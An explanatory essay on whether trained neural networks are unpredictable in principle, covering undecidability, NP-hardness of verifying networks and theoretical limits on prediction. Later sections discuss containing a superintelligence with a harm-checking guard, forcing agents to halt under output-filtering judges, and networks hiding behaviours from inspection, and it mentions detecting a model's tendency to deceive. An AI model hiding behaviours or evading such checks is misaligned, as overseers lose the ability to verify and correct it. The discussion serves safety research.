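# Are neural networks unpredictable in principle or only in practice?

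## What is the claim, and what does “unpredictable in principle” mean?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer starts with more or less random weights, and an automatic procedure, called training, adjusts them until the network does well at some task, such as continuing a text or labelling a picture. Almost all of today's prominent AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain neural networks. Because no person wrote the rules a network follows, its makers often cannot predict what it will do. Some writers go further and hold that nobody could, even in principle. Whether they are right depends on what one wants to predict and what prevents the prediction.

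### How a trained network works

A small example shows how training works. Suppose a developer wants a program that converts Celsius into Fahrenheit. The developer could write the rule directly, telling the program to multiply by 1.8 and add 32. Alternatively, the developer could write only the form of the rule, output = w × input + b, give the weights w and b arbitrary starting values, and supply some correct pairs of temperatures (0 and 32, 100 and 212). The training procedure computes the program's output for one pair and measures how far it is from the right answer with a score called the "loss". It then uses calculus to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. After enough rounds, w is close to 1.8 and b is close to 32, although the developer never entered those values.

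A large network contains many such weighted sums, arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. Between layers, it applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. This step lets the network imitate very complicated functions; without it, the whole network would reduce to one big weighted sum. In early 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* put the number of weights in current systems at billions or trillions, and the number of operations needed to train a leading model at 10^25 to 10^26. The network's *learned logic* is the procedure that its finished weights carry out, which no person wrote down.

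Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *forward pass* runs a text through the network once, from the first layer to the last, in a number of steps fixed in advance. It produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities (raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total) and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text, and the next forward pass begins. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott compares the network's weights to knobs, like those that set a shower's temperature, which training turns bit by bit until the model predicts the next word well. Further rounds of training then push the model to follow instructions and work through hard problems in steps.

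A model may write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input for the next forward pass, so the model gets far more computation than one pass allows. Developers can also place the model in an *agent loop*, where surrounding software repeatedly treats the model's output as an instruction, such as to search the web or run a program, carries it out, and returns the result as new input. An agent's behavior therefore depends on both its weights and the web pages, files and people it encounters.

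When a program is written line by line, somebody can usually point to the line responsible for a given behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that if a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it is because a human programmed it to. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake in the third paragraph after getting the first two right.

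### The claim and its holders

Stated as an argument, the claim runs:

1. Training constructs the logic of a neural network. No person designs it.
2. So no person knows what that logic is.
3. To foresee what a system will do, one has to know its logic.
4. So nobody can foresee what a trained network will do.

The absence of a designer does not by itself make a network's logic unknown. Nobody designed the 1.8 in the learned temperature converter, yet anyone can read the number and recognise it. The learned converter and the written one are the same program, so they are equally predictable. A language model differs because nobody can read its billions of weights this way. That is a separate fact about size and legibility, and it needs its own evidence.

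The third premise is weak as well. People can predict much of what a thing will do without knowing how it works, as most drivers do with a gearbox. And knowing the logic may not be enough to predict the result. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have explained exactly what every number inside it meant, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet the engineers could not have listed its moves before a match because, as Aguirre points out, a person who could foresee all the moves of a top chess program could play as well as it does.

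Finally, the conclusion uses the word "can", but the premises are only that nobody does know the logic. To conclude that nobody could know it, one has to add a theorem, a limit on computation, or a limit on human minds.

Aguirre words the claim most boldly, writing that general-purpose AI systems, as developers now create them, are "unpredictable in practice and even in principle". Aguirre contrasts them with ordinary software and with networks trained for one narrow task, which can produce surprising results but only within a fixed scope. A chess program, for example, makes moves no human would have guessed, but it only plays chess. With a general-purpose system, the scope, the kinds of behaviour and the particular results may all be surprising. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model turned out to have many abilities that its trainers had neither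 predicted nor intended.

Aguirre gives three grounds for this. First, theorems show that there is no general way to tell what an algorithm will do without running it. Second, the outputs of AI systems contain randomness. Third, training can produce unexpected abilities, which Aguirre considers the most important of the three grounds for safety. The words "in principle" would have to rest on the theorems, which apply to algorithms in general, including those that people write by hand. The unexpected abilities are specific to trained networks, but Aguirre cites no theorem about them.

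Aguirre also restricts the claim, arguing that developers could in principle build systems with guaranteed limits on their behaviour. A guarantee here means a probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, such as the mean time between failures. The best reason to believe such a figure would be a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the system down. In March 2025 Aguirre thought such proofs were feasible for short programs and simple properties, and hoped that AI-powered proof software would extend them to the programs wrapped around a model, and perhaps to models themselves. So "unpredictable in principle" applies to a way of building AI, not to every possible network.

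In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares titled the chapter on how AI systems are made "Grown, Not Crafted". The book's *Resources for Chapter 2* contrasts these systems with handcrafted software. Because AIs are grown, they write in the book's *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, developers have "limited ability to control or predict their behavior". Their example is Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which began calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software would assume the developers put this behavior in. Someone who knows about training would also consider the possibility that the developers were training the model toward something else and could not tell what other behavior would change.

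Yet Yudkowsky and Soares describe a practical obstacle, though an enormous one. They discuss a demonstration at Transluce, an independent research lab, with a small language model that judged 9.11 to be bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked up which parts of the network were most active on the word "bigger", and found parts that had earlier responded to the September 11 attacks, to dates and to Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:9. When they suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work, but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line handwritten program. He and Soares guess that the field that studies the insides of networks is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be. They would gladly see a billion dollars spent on it, which would make no sense if they thought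 its goal was logically impossible.

Amodei draws a more hopeful conclusion from much the same facts. He too says that AI systems are grown more than built. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but the exact shape of the plant is "impossible to predict". Similarly, a developer sets the architecture, data and training method, but the mechanisms inside the model emerge by themselves. Amodei thinks research can close the resulting gap in knowledge. In April 2025 he was ready to "bet strongly" that within five to ten years there would be an "MRI for AI", a scan of a finished model that reliably shows problems such as a tendency to deceive. This is consistent with his claim about unpredictability, because a botanist can examine a grown plant even if nobody could have predicted its shape. One may still doubt that such a scan will arrive in that time, and even if it does, finding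 a tendency to lie would not show which lie the model will tell on a particular occasion.

Trott draws the same distinction between two kinds of ignorance, using an imaginary machine. Engineers adjust a contraption of cogs and levers until it emits the right patterns of exhaust fumes, then discover that it can also drive. They know every cog, but they don't know why adjusting the machine to produce the fumes also made it able to drive, or which cogs do the steering. Similarly, people lack a theory of which abilities training will produce in a language model, and they also lack an account of how the weights produce the abilities it has.

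### What one may want to predict

Suppose a bank plans to put a language model on its website to answer customers. The bank might want to know which answer the model will give to a particular question, which is *exact prediction*, or how often the model will state a wrong interest rate across the questions customers actually ask, which is *statistical prediction*. Its lawyers may want a *guarantee*, meaning a proof that, over a stated set of inputs, the model never reveals another customer's balance, or does so at no more than a stated rate. The company that trains the model would also like to know, before training, what abilities and habits the finished network will have.

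Success or failure at one of these does not imply the same result at the others. For example, an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which ones.

A calculation shows the gap between predicting a model in principle and in practice. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5) tokens, there are (10^5)^10 = 10^50 possible inputs of exactly ten tokens, close to the number of atoms in the Earth. This list is finite, and finding the model's next-token probabilities for each input takes one forward pass, which always finishes. So in principle somebody could go through the whole list and know for certain how the model begins its response to every ten-token input. In practice nobody ever will, because a machine that completed a billion billion forward passes per second would need 10^32 seconds, more than two hundred trillion times the age of the universe.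 With twenty tokens the number of inputs rises to 10^100, and real inputs can be much longer because users paste in whole documents.

Exact prediction for one input does not suffer from this at all: it takes a single entry on the list. Nor does statistical prediction suffer much. Suppose the bank draws 10,000 inputs at random and finds a fault in 200 of the responses. Then the rate of faults over the whole list very probably lies between 1.7 and 2.3 percent, and the margin would be the same if the list were a billion times longer. (A random list of tokens is mostly gibberish, so the bank had better draw from questions like those its customers ask, and hope that next year's customers ask similar ones.)

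The lawyers have a problem even if the 10,000 trials turn up no faults. The usual statistical bound would then put the fault rate below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Across 10^50 inputs, that still allows up to about 3 × 10^46 faulty ones, and anyone trying to break the model will be looking for them.

Still, we can learn something about every case without checking each one. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without trying them all. Proofs of this kind exist for trained networks too. The formula that turns scores into probabilities raises e to some power, and the result is always greater than zero. So for all 10^50 inputs, and whatever the weights, the model gives every token in its vocabulary some chance of coming next (leaving aside that computers round the tiniest numbers to zero and that developers often cut off improbable tokens).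 This prediction requires no forward pass, but it is unwelcome because it means that no output is impossible for the bare model. If a programmer adds a line of code that removes a certain token from everything the model puts out, the user will never see that token, whatever the input or weights.

Both proofs are easy because they rely on the formula and the filter, which people wrote. Proving that the model "never reveals a customer's balance" is harder, because there are countless ways to reveal a number, and whether the model uses one of them depends on its learned logic. The number 10^50 has nothing to do with learning, since a handwritten program that accepts ten tokens has just as many possible inputs. But the handwritten program may have a structure that lets a short argument cover all of them, which a trained network may lack.

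### Six meanings of "cannot"

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force in nature, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. We can use the demon to test what is unpredictable "in principle" by asking which obstacles to predicting a neural network would remain if the demon had the network's weights and unlimited time.

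The demon fails if nothing fixes the outcome beforehand. Sampling usually isn't such a case, even though the same question can receive different answers on different days. Software usually takes its random numbers from a formula that starts from a seed number, so anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw. A developer can also turn sampling off and always take the most probable token. In an agent loop, however, the next input may be an email that nobody has written yet, and the weights don't determine what it will say. The same limit applies to an ordinary program that sorts incoming mail.

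An outcome may also be fixed and yet *uncomputable*. Some questions have a definite answer in every case, but no single method can find it in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If the demon can only compute, however fast, it can't solve this problem either. Aguirre has in mind the theorems that prove such limits. We already know that a forward pass will stop, because it has a fixed number of steps, but an agent loop with no limit on its length might not.

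The list of 10^50 inputs shows how an outcome can be computable but *infeasible* to compute. Only the demon can read the whole list, so for everyone else the difference between infeasible and impossible matters little unless there is a better method.

Some processes have no *shortcut*, so one can find out where they lead only by going through them. *Weak Emergence*, by the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), uses this idea to define weak emergence for systems made of small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the starting conditions (plus any outside input), but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule repeatedly.

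Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, a living cell survives if two or three of them are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Some patterns never change, and some repeat for ever. The "R pentomino", a pattern of five living cells, grows irregularly and throws off small travelling patterns known as gliders. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to let it run. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

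Bedau thinks that however fast or clever a "Laplacian supercalculator" like the demon was, "she would still need to simulate", because no shortcut derivation exists. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records an objection from Wilson (2013) that weak emergence describes only our knowledge, not the system itself. If that is right, the lack of a shortcut is closer to plain ignorance. Either way, Bedau concludes that such systems are predictable in principle, because simulation can derive the outcome from complete information about the parts.

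Rates fare better still. By running many random starting patterns, one can measure how often a glider appears early on, and sum up the result in a small law: for a random pattern, the probability is k. So statistical prediction can succeed where exact prediction has no shortcut. It is worth noticing, too, who wrote the rule. Conway did, it fits into one sentence, and everybody who plays the game knows it. Whatever makes the R pentomino hard to foresee, learned logic is not the cause. (Stephen Wolfram's name for the lack of any shortcut is computational irreducibility, and whether trained networks have this property is a question in its own right.)

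A further obstacle to prediction is that human beings may be unable to take in the whole process. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters for judging its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing all of that impossible. The demon does not have this limitation, but Humphreys thinks that no human can examine and justify every step of a large computer simulation, because there are too many steps and they go by too fast. Iñaki San Pedro has since argued in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which seems right for networks, since researchers can follow some parts and not others.

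Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose equations and code are written by scientists, so opacity does not require learned logic either. Nor does it require computers. A writer at the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), applying Humphreys's notion to AI, observes that people have long lived with processes whose inputs and outputs are all they can see, including much of what goes on in our own brains. A trained network has the further problem that its weights are unlabeled. The author of a weather simulation cannot follow the run but knows which variable is pressure and which is wind, whereas the owner of a network can print out every weight and find no such label. Knowing the weights is a bit like knowing the atoms in a car. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone who asks how a differential works, the part that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, wants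 to hear about gears, not quantum fields.

Humphreys also dismisses the idea of a computer that calculates everything in no time as a "philosophical fantasy". A prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that runs slower than the weather is useless for forecasting, whatever is possible in principle. Humphreys and Bedau are applying different standards rather than disagreeing. Bedau asks whether a derivation exists, while Humphreys asks whether anyone can have it in time. A network can be predictable by both standards, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the copy on a customer's question before the public version answers.

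Running a copy of a network gives its answer without explaining it, so people may be able to predict a network they don't understand. Mario Krenn, who works on AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, fears that physicists will soon have computer solutions they can no longer understand. He calls this a "dystopia of future science", since the point of physics is to understand things from first principles, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*, in the German magazine Spektrum, reports such a case, in which an AI model found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors and nobody understands why it works. But physicists must have some way to tell how well the design will perform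 in order to call it better, so they can predict the detector's performance even though they can't explain it. Deep Blue was the opposite case, because people could explain how it worked but couldn't predict its moves.

Krenn expects that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. There is modest evidence that people can learn some of what a network has learned. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters study concepts from AlphaZero, the company's self-taught chess program, by solving puzzles instead of reading explanations. According to Newsroom America, the grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas, though it is hard to judge how complete it was. This method suits chess, but most sciences have nothing like chess puzzles.

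Some people think the limit on comprehension is more fundamental. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, offers a proof that people cannot predict a system more intelligent than themselves. Whether or not the proof works, it depends on the system's intelligence, so it would also apply to a superhumanly intelligent program written by hand.

The remaining obstacle is that people do not know the procedure *yet*. Humphreys calls this opacity, relative to a particular person at a particular time, as distinct from "essential" opacity. Amodei thinks this is the trouble with neural networks. It is also the only one of the six obstacles that follows at all directly from nobody having written the network's logic. An author normally knows the procedure from the start, while the owner of a trained network has to discover it. How much anyone can discover, and with how much effort, is an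 empirical matter. Researchers have so far failed to read a large language model from end to end, but this does not settle the matter, because they would have failed by now whether the task is impossible for human beings or merely long.

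## Do theorems about undecidable and hard problems show that networks cannot be predicted?

A theorem might show that a task is impossible, which years of failing at it would not. Writers who call AI unpredictable in principle usually rely on two theorems, one that Alan Turing published in the 1930s and one that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Both concern computer programs in general, so applying them to trained networks requires a further argument.

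### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program of a few lines can try positive whole numbers in turn and stop if it finds a, b, c and an n greater than 2 such that a^n + b^n = c^n. The program is easy to read, but proving that it never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. The halting problem asks for one method that can determine whether any given program stops on any given input.

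Running the program gives the observer an answer only if the program stops. If it is still running after a year, the observer has learned very little, because it could stop the next day.

Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a programmer had a checker, H, that was always right, they could write a program, D, that takes the code of any program P and uses H to check whether P would stop when given its own code as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong and no such checker can exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will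 have a sequel. The catalogue is wrong if an author looks up the entry for their book and then does the opposite.

A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no program answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. The halting problem is undecidable, and by Rice's theorem so is every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. The theorem applies to "ever prints the letter X" but not to "has more than a thousand lines", which concerns the program's text and not its behaviour.

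The proof turns any checker for such a property into a checker for halting. Suppose somebody has a checker for the letter X and wants to know whether program T stops on input I. They write a new program that runs T on I with the screen switched off and then prints an X. The new program prints an X if T stops, and otherwise never gets that far. So the checker for X would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For another property, replace the last step with a program that has it. (This assumes that a program stuck for ever in its first step lacks the property. If it has the property, run the argument on the opposite property instead.)

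### From all programs to one AI system

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses harm in place of the letter X. The paper describes a guard for a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more intelligent than any human. Before the machine acts, the guard checks whether the machine's program, run on the current state of the world, would harm people, and blocks it if so. The paper then describes a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an arbitrary input I and afterwards carries out an instruction that harms people. This program does harm if and only if T stops on I, so a perfect guard would solve the halting problem.

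This shows only that no guard works for all programs. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complicated as the world. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* takes a similar step, combining Turing's result with Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any formal AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, also cites Rice's theorem, separately from his proof about superior intelligence. He grants that statistical prediction can still beat chance.

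The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but its behaviour is easy to predict when it is running a calculator. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including this one, yet anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but many particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved.

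Undecidability is never a property of a single case. A particular program either stops on a particular input or it doesn't, so a program that only prints "yes" or one that only prints "no" must give the right answer. Nobody may know which of the two is right, though someone might find out later. The nearest thing to an individually undecidable program is one whose behaviour mathematicians cannot settle from their usual axioms. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson constructed one in 2016. It is a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer of Turing's proof, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. It has almost 8,000 states, or sets of rules, and presumably runs for ever, but nobody can prove this from the standard axioms if those axioms are consistent. Yedidia and Aaronson had to design it for this purpose, which supports CSER's remark that writing a program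 that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply, reasonably, that even tiny programs can be too hard for people to predict in practice. Their example is the busy beaver, the Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on its tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of states. For five states, the record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, but in 2021 nobody could yet prove that about forty other machines never stop. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved it in 2024, using special arguments for the hardest machines. The collaborators have no method that will work for every number of states. So the theorem did not prevent an answer for all five-state machines, but it does mean that there will always be larger machines that need new ideas.

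The theorems also allow for a checker that sometimes gives no answer. The compiler for the programming language Java, for example, rejects any program in which it can't establish that each local variable has a value before the program uses it. It therefore rejects some programs that would have run correctly, but accepts none with that fault. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, but conclude that the best case is a small but positive rate of error. This is right for a checker that must answer "harmful" or "harmless" every time, but one that blocks whatever it can't clear may make errors only by blocking harmless programs. It becomes less useful as it blocks more of them, and a checker that blocked every program would be safe but have no use.

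Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restricted methods will ever suit a superintelligence. They write that engineers prove the correctness of train-scheduling software, but a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs powerful sensors and a general-purpose programming language. CSER answers that a highly capable AI need not run arbitrary programs, only ones likely to finish and help with the problem at hand. This answer is slightly weaker now that developers routinely let agents write and run their own code. Still, the code an agent writes to sort a spreadsheet is not arbitrary, and the surrounding software can stop it after ten seconds.

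In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because, he argues, anyone who can control that can control the rest. He grants that people can fully verify a fixed program for noughts and crosses from its source code. Almost every system people use falls between these two, and an impossibility result for the hardest case does not carry over to the easier ones.

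### Networks that stop and loops that may not

Neither theorem applies to a single forward pass, because the pass always stops and a model that accepts inputs of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs. Melo and colleagues point out that if an input is L bits long, one can run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each output. Any question about the outputs is therefore decidable if a program can do the checking. This method is hopeless in practice, since there are 10^50 inputs of only ten tokens, but a question is undecidable only if no method can answer it, however long it runs.

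In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network, which has loops that feed its results back into it at every step, can imitate any Turing machine. The network stores the machine's tape in the digits of a number. Suppose it holds 0.3121. Dividing by 10 and adding 0.2 gives 0.23121, which has a new digit, 2, at the front. Multiplying by 10 and dropping the whole part removes that digit again. Two such numbers can hold the whole tape, one for each side of the place where the machine is reading, and with a suitable choice of digits the network can do all this with weighted sums and simple cut-offs. In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved a similar result for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided that it calculates with unlimited precision and may go on producing output indefinitely.

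Systems that can carry out any computation in this way are *Turing-complete*, and what they will eventually do is undecidable in general. Undecidability follows more directly for an agent that can write and run programs, because deciding whether any given program stops is the halting problem. But all these results assume unlimited memory. The networks in use typically store each number in 16 bits or fewer, a language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and the disk where an agent saves its notes has finite space.

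The halting problem is decidable for a computer with limited memory. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M possible states. If it runs undisturbed for more than 2^M steps, it must repeat a state, and from then on it loops forever. We can therefore find out whether a program halts by waiting that long, but this is impractical even for a small memory. One megabit, less than an ordinary photograph takes up, allows 2^1,000,000 states, a number with over 300,000 digits.

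Setting a time limit helps much more, because the halting problem is about what a program will ever do, however long it runs. For any program and its inputs, we can decide whether it will print an X within its next thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. A bank that uses an agent to work on its accounts only needs to know what the agent will do over a limited period, such as this year.

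Melo and colleagues turn this into a rule for building AI: use only systems that are certain to stop. Agents break the rule, because each added loop may run on without end. Some developers even lengthen the loops on purpose, by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tries to end its chain of thought. The remedy they propose is a counter, or something equivalent, that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. The final states should be few enough for human experts to examine one by one, perhaps 2^5, or 32. And the time allowed should be more like 2^80 steps than 2^1,000,000. (A machine that completed a billion billion steps per second would get through 2^80 of them in two weeks.)

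Once a system is certain to stop, a separate judge program can filter its outputs, replacing any it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The combined system then never produces an output that the judge rejects, whatever the weights. The line of code that deletes a forbidden token gives the same kind of guarantee.

The rule leaves much unsolved. Somebody has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice. Nobody knows how to write a program that recognises every harmful answer to, say, a question about chemistry. A judge that examines one output at a time may also approve a series of outputs that do harm together. An agent that is guaranteed to stop can still do harm, since it can empty an account in far fewer than a thousand steps. Melo and colleagues say that their rule only makes it *decidable* whether a system does what people want. The check may still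 take far too long, and the system may fail it.

They also suggest putting the time limit into the system's goals, as a penalty that grows with every step until it outweighs any possible reward. This is much weaker than a counter in the surrounding software, which stops the agent whatever it has learned. The penalty works only if the agent has learned to minimise it, and somebody would have to check whether its learned logic does that.

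### Decidable but hard

Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to answer a decidable question grows with the size of the input. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check all 44,850 pairs in a proposed group in an instant. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group, and there are far too many to try.

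The class P contains the problems that can be solved quickly, and the class NP contains those whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Therefore, either all of the tens of thousands of NP-complete problems have fast methods or none do.

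The standard example is 3-SAT. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or", such as

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

For a network, the corresponding question is whether some permitted input produces a given output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers with zero between layers. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in the proof and showed that the result holds even for networks with a single ReLU layer.

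A small version of the argument fits on a page. Write ReLU(v) for v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the inputs x, y and z lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and give the network one unit per clause:

- for the clause (x or y or z), the unit ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
- for the clause (not x or not y or z), the unit ReLU(x + y − z − 1)

Each unit gives 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's output is the sum of these values, which is the number of false clauses. The input (1, 1, 0) gives an output of 1 because the second clause is false. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 0, so it satisfies the formula.

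The input (½, ½, ½) also gives 0, although each variable must be either 0 (false) or 1 (true). Adding ½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x) to the output for each variable x rules out such inputs, because this term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output can then be 0 only if the formula has a solution. The same method quickly turns any 3-SAT formula into a network, so a fast way to tell whether networks can reach a given output would give a fast way to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. The question about networks is also in NP, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed input.

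This kind of hardness affects guarantees, not exact or statistical prediction. It is also a worst-case result, so it shows only that no method of proving guarantees is fast on *every* network, unless P equals NP. The networks in the proof are built from logical formulas, which determine their weights without any training. A method could be slow on those networks and still be fast on every network that anybody wants to use.

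That has happened with 3-SAT and its relatives. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve formulas with enormous numbers of variables, using programs that learn a new clause from each dead end to avoid repeating it. These programs exploit structure in formulas that come from real designs. Trained networks may also have helpful structure, and Katz and colleagues published their proof together with a tool that verifies small networks. But no theorem guarantees such structure. A language model has vastly more units than those small networks, and training selects for good performance, not for being easy to check. People have to find out by trying how hard trained networks are to verify. Standard assumptions in cryptography, however, go beyond the worst case and imply that some networks can contain hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection would find.

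### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Proving that a problem is NP-complete does not establish how slow the best method has to be. For that, researchers often assume the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, every method for 3-SAT with n variables needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0, so each additional variable multiplies the work by at least a fixed factor. A stronger version, SETH, implies that as the clauses get longer, no method does substantially better than trying all 2^n combinations.

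Both are false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a model there independently found another, with no human input to the core algorithm. Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In OpenAI's algorithm the exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n) instead of like n. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly.

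The algorithm will not help anyone verify a network faster. Szeider calculated from its settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the clause-learning programs that engineers already use.

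The refutation does undermine certain lower bounds. The recipe above turns a formula with n variables into a network with n inputs, so if ETH had been true, the question about networks would also take at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. That argument no longer works, and neither does any other that relies on ETH to show that checking a network must take exponential time. The conclusion may still be true, since, as Computational Complexity notes, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false, and the new algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP-complete problems. One of these is Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. The best known methods take about 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. It is easy to build Subset Sum into a network as well, with one input per number and an output that measures the distance from the target,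 so a faster way to solve 3-SAT does not amount to a faster way to check networks.

The NP-completeness results still hold, because their proofs never used the hypothesis. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Computational Complexity. If somebody proved them equal and found a practical method, the hardness of these questions would no longer be an obstacle, but the halting problem would still be undecidable.

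### The same theorems for programs that people write

None of these proofs involves learning. Turing's D is a handwritten program, and so is the search for a counterexample to Fermat. A program of a few lines can evaluate a 3-SAT formula, and deciding whether any input makes it print "true" is the same NP-complete problem as before. If undecidability or NP-completeness made trained networks unpredictable in principle, it would also make ordinary software, such as a payroll program, unpredictable in principle.

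Programmers can cope with undecidability because they don't write arbitrary programs. Someone who writes a loop that counts down from ten knows why it will end, and careful engineers choose designs for which they can give such reasons. CSER cites an operating system that people have formally proved correct. Training supplies no such reasons. That is a disadvantage of learned logic, but the theorems don't depend on it, and they would hold even if every program came with perfect documentation. Turing wrote in 1950 that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", in a passage that Alfonseca and colleagues put at the head of their paper. He was thinking of programs that people had written by hand, and he blamed his surprise largely on not having done enough calculation beforehand.

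## Is running a network the only way to know what it will do?

Turing could have avoided his surprise by doing all the calculation beforehand, but then he would have done the machine's work himself. A prediction is most useful when it takes less work than the process it predicts. The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks that many processes cannot be predicted with less work than it takes to run them, and he calls this property computational irreducibility. If trained networks have it, people can find out what a network will do only by running it or by doing something equally laborious, and studying the weights will not give them a shortcut.

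### Automata with and without shortcuts

Wolfram's examples are elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than the Game of Life. Each is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by listing its results for 111, 110, 101 and so on down to 000, and reading the list as a binary number.

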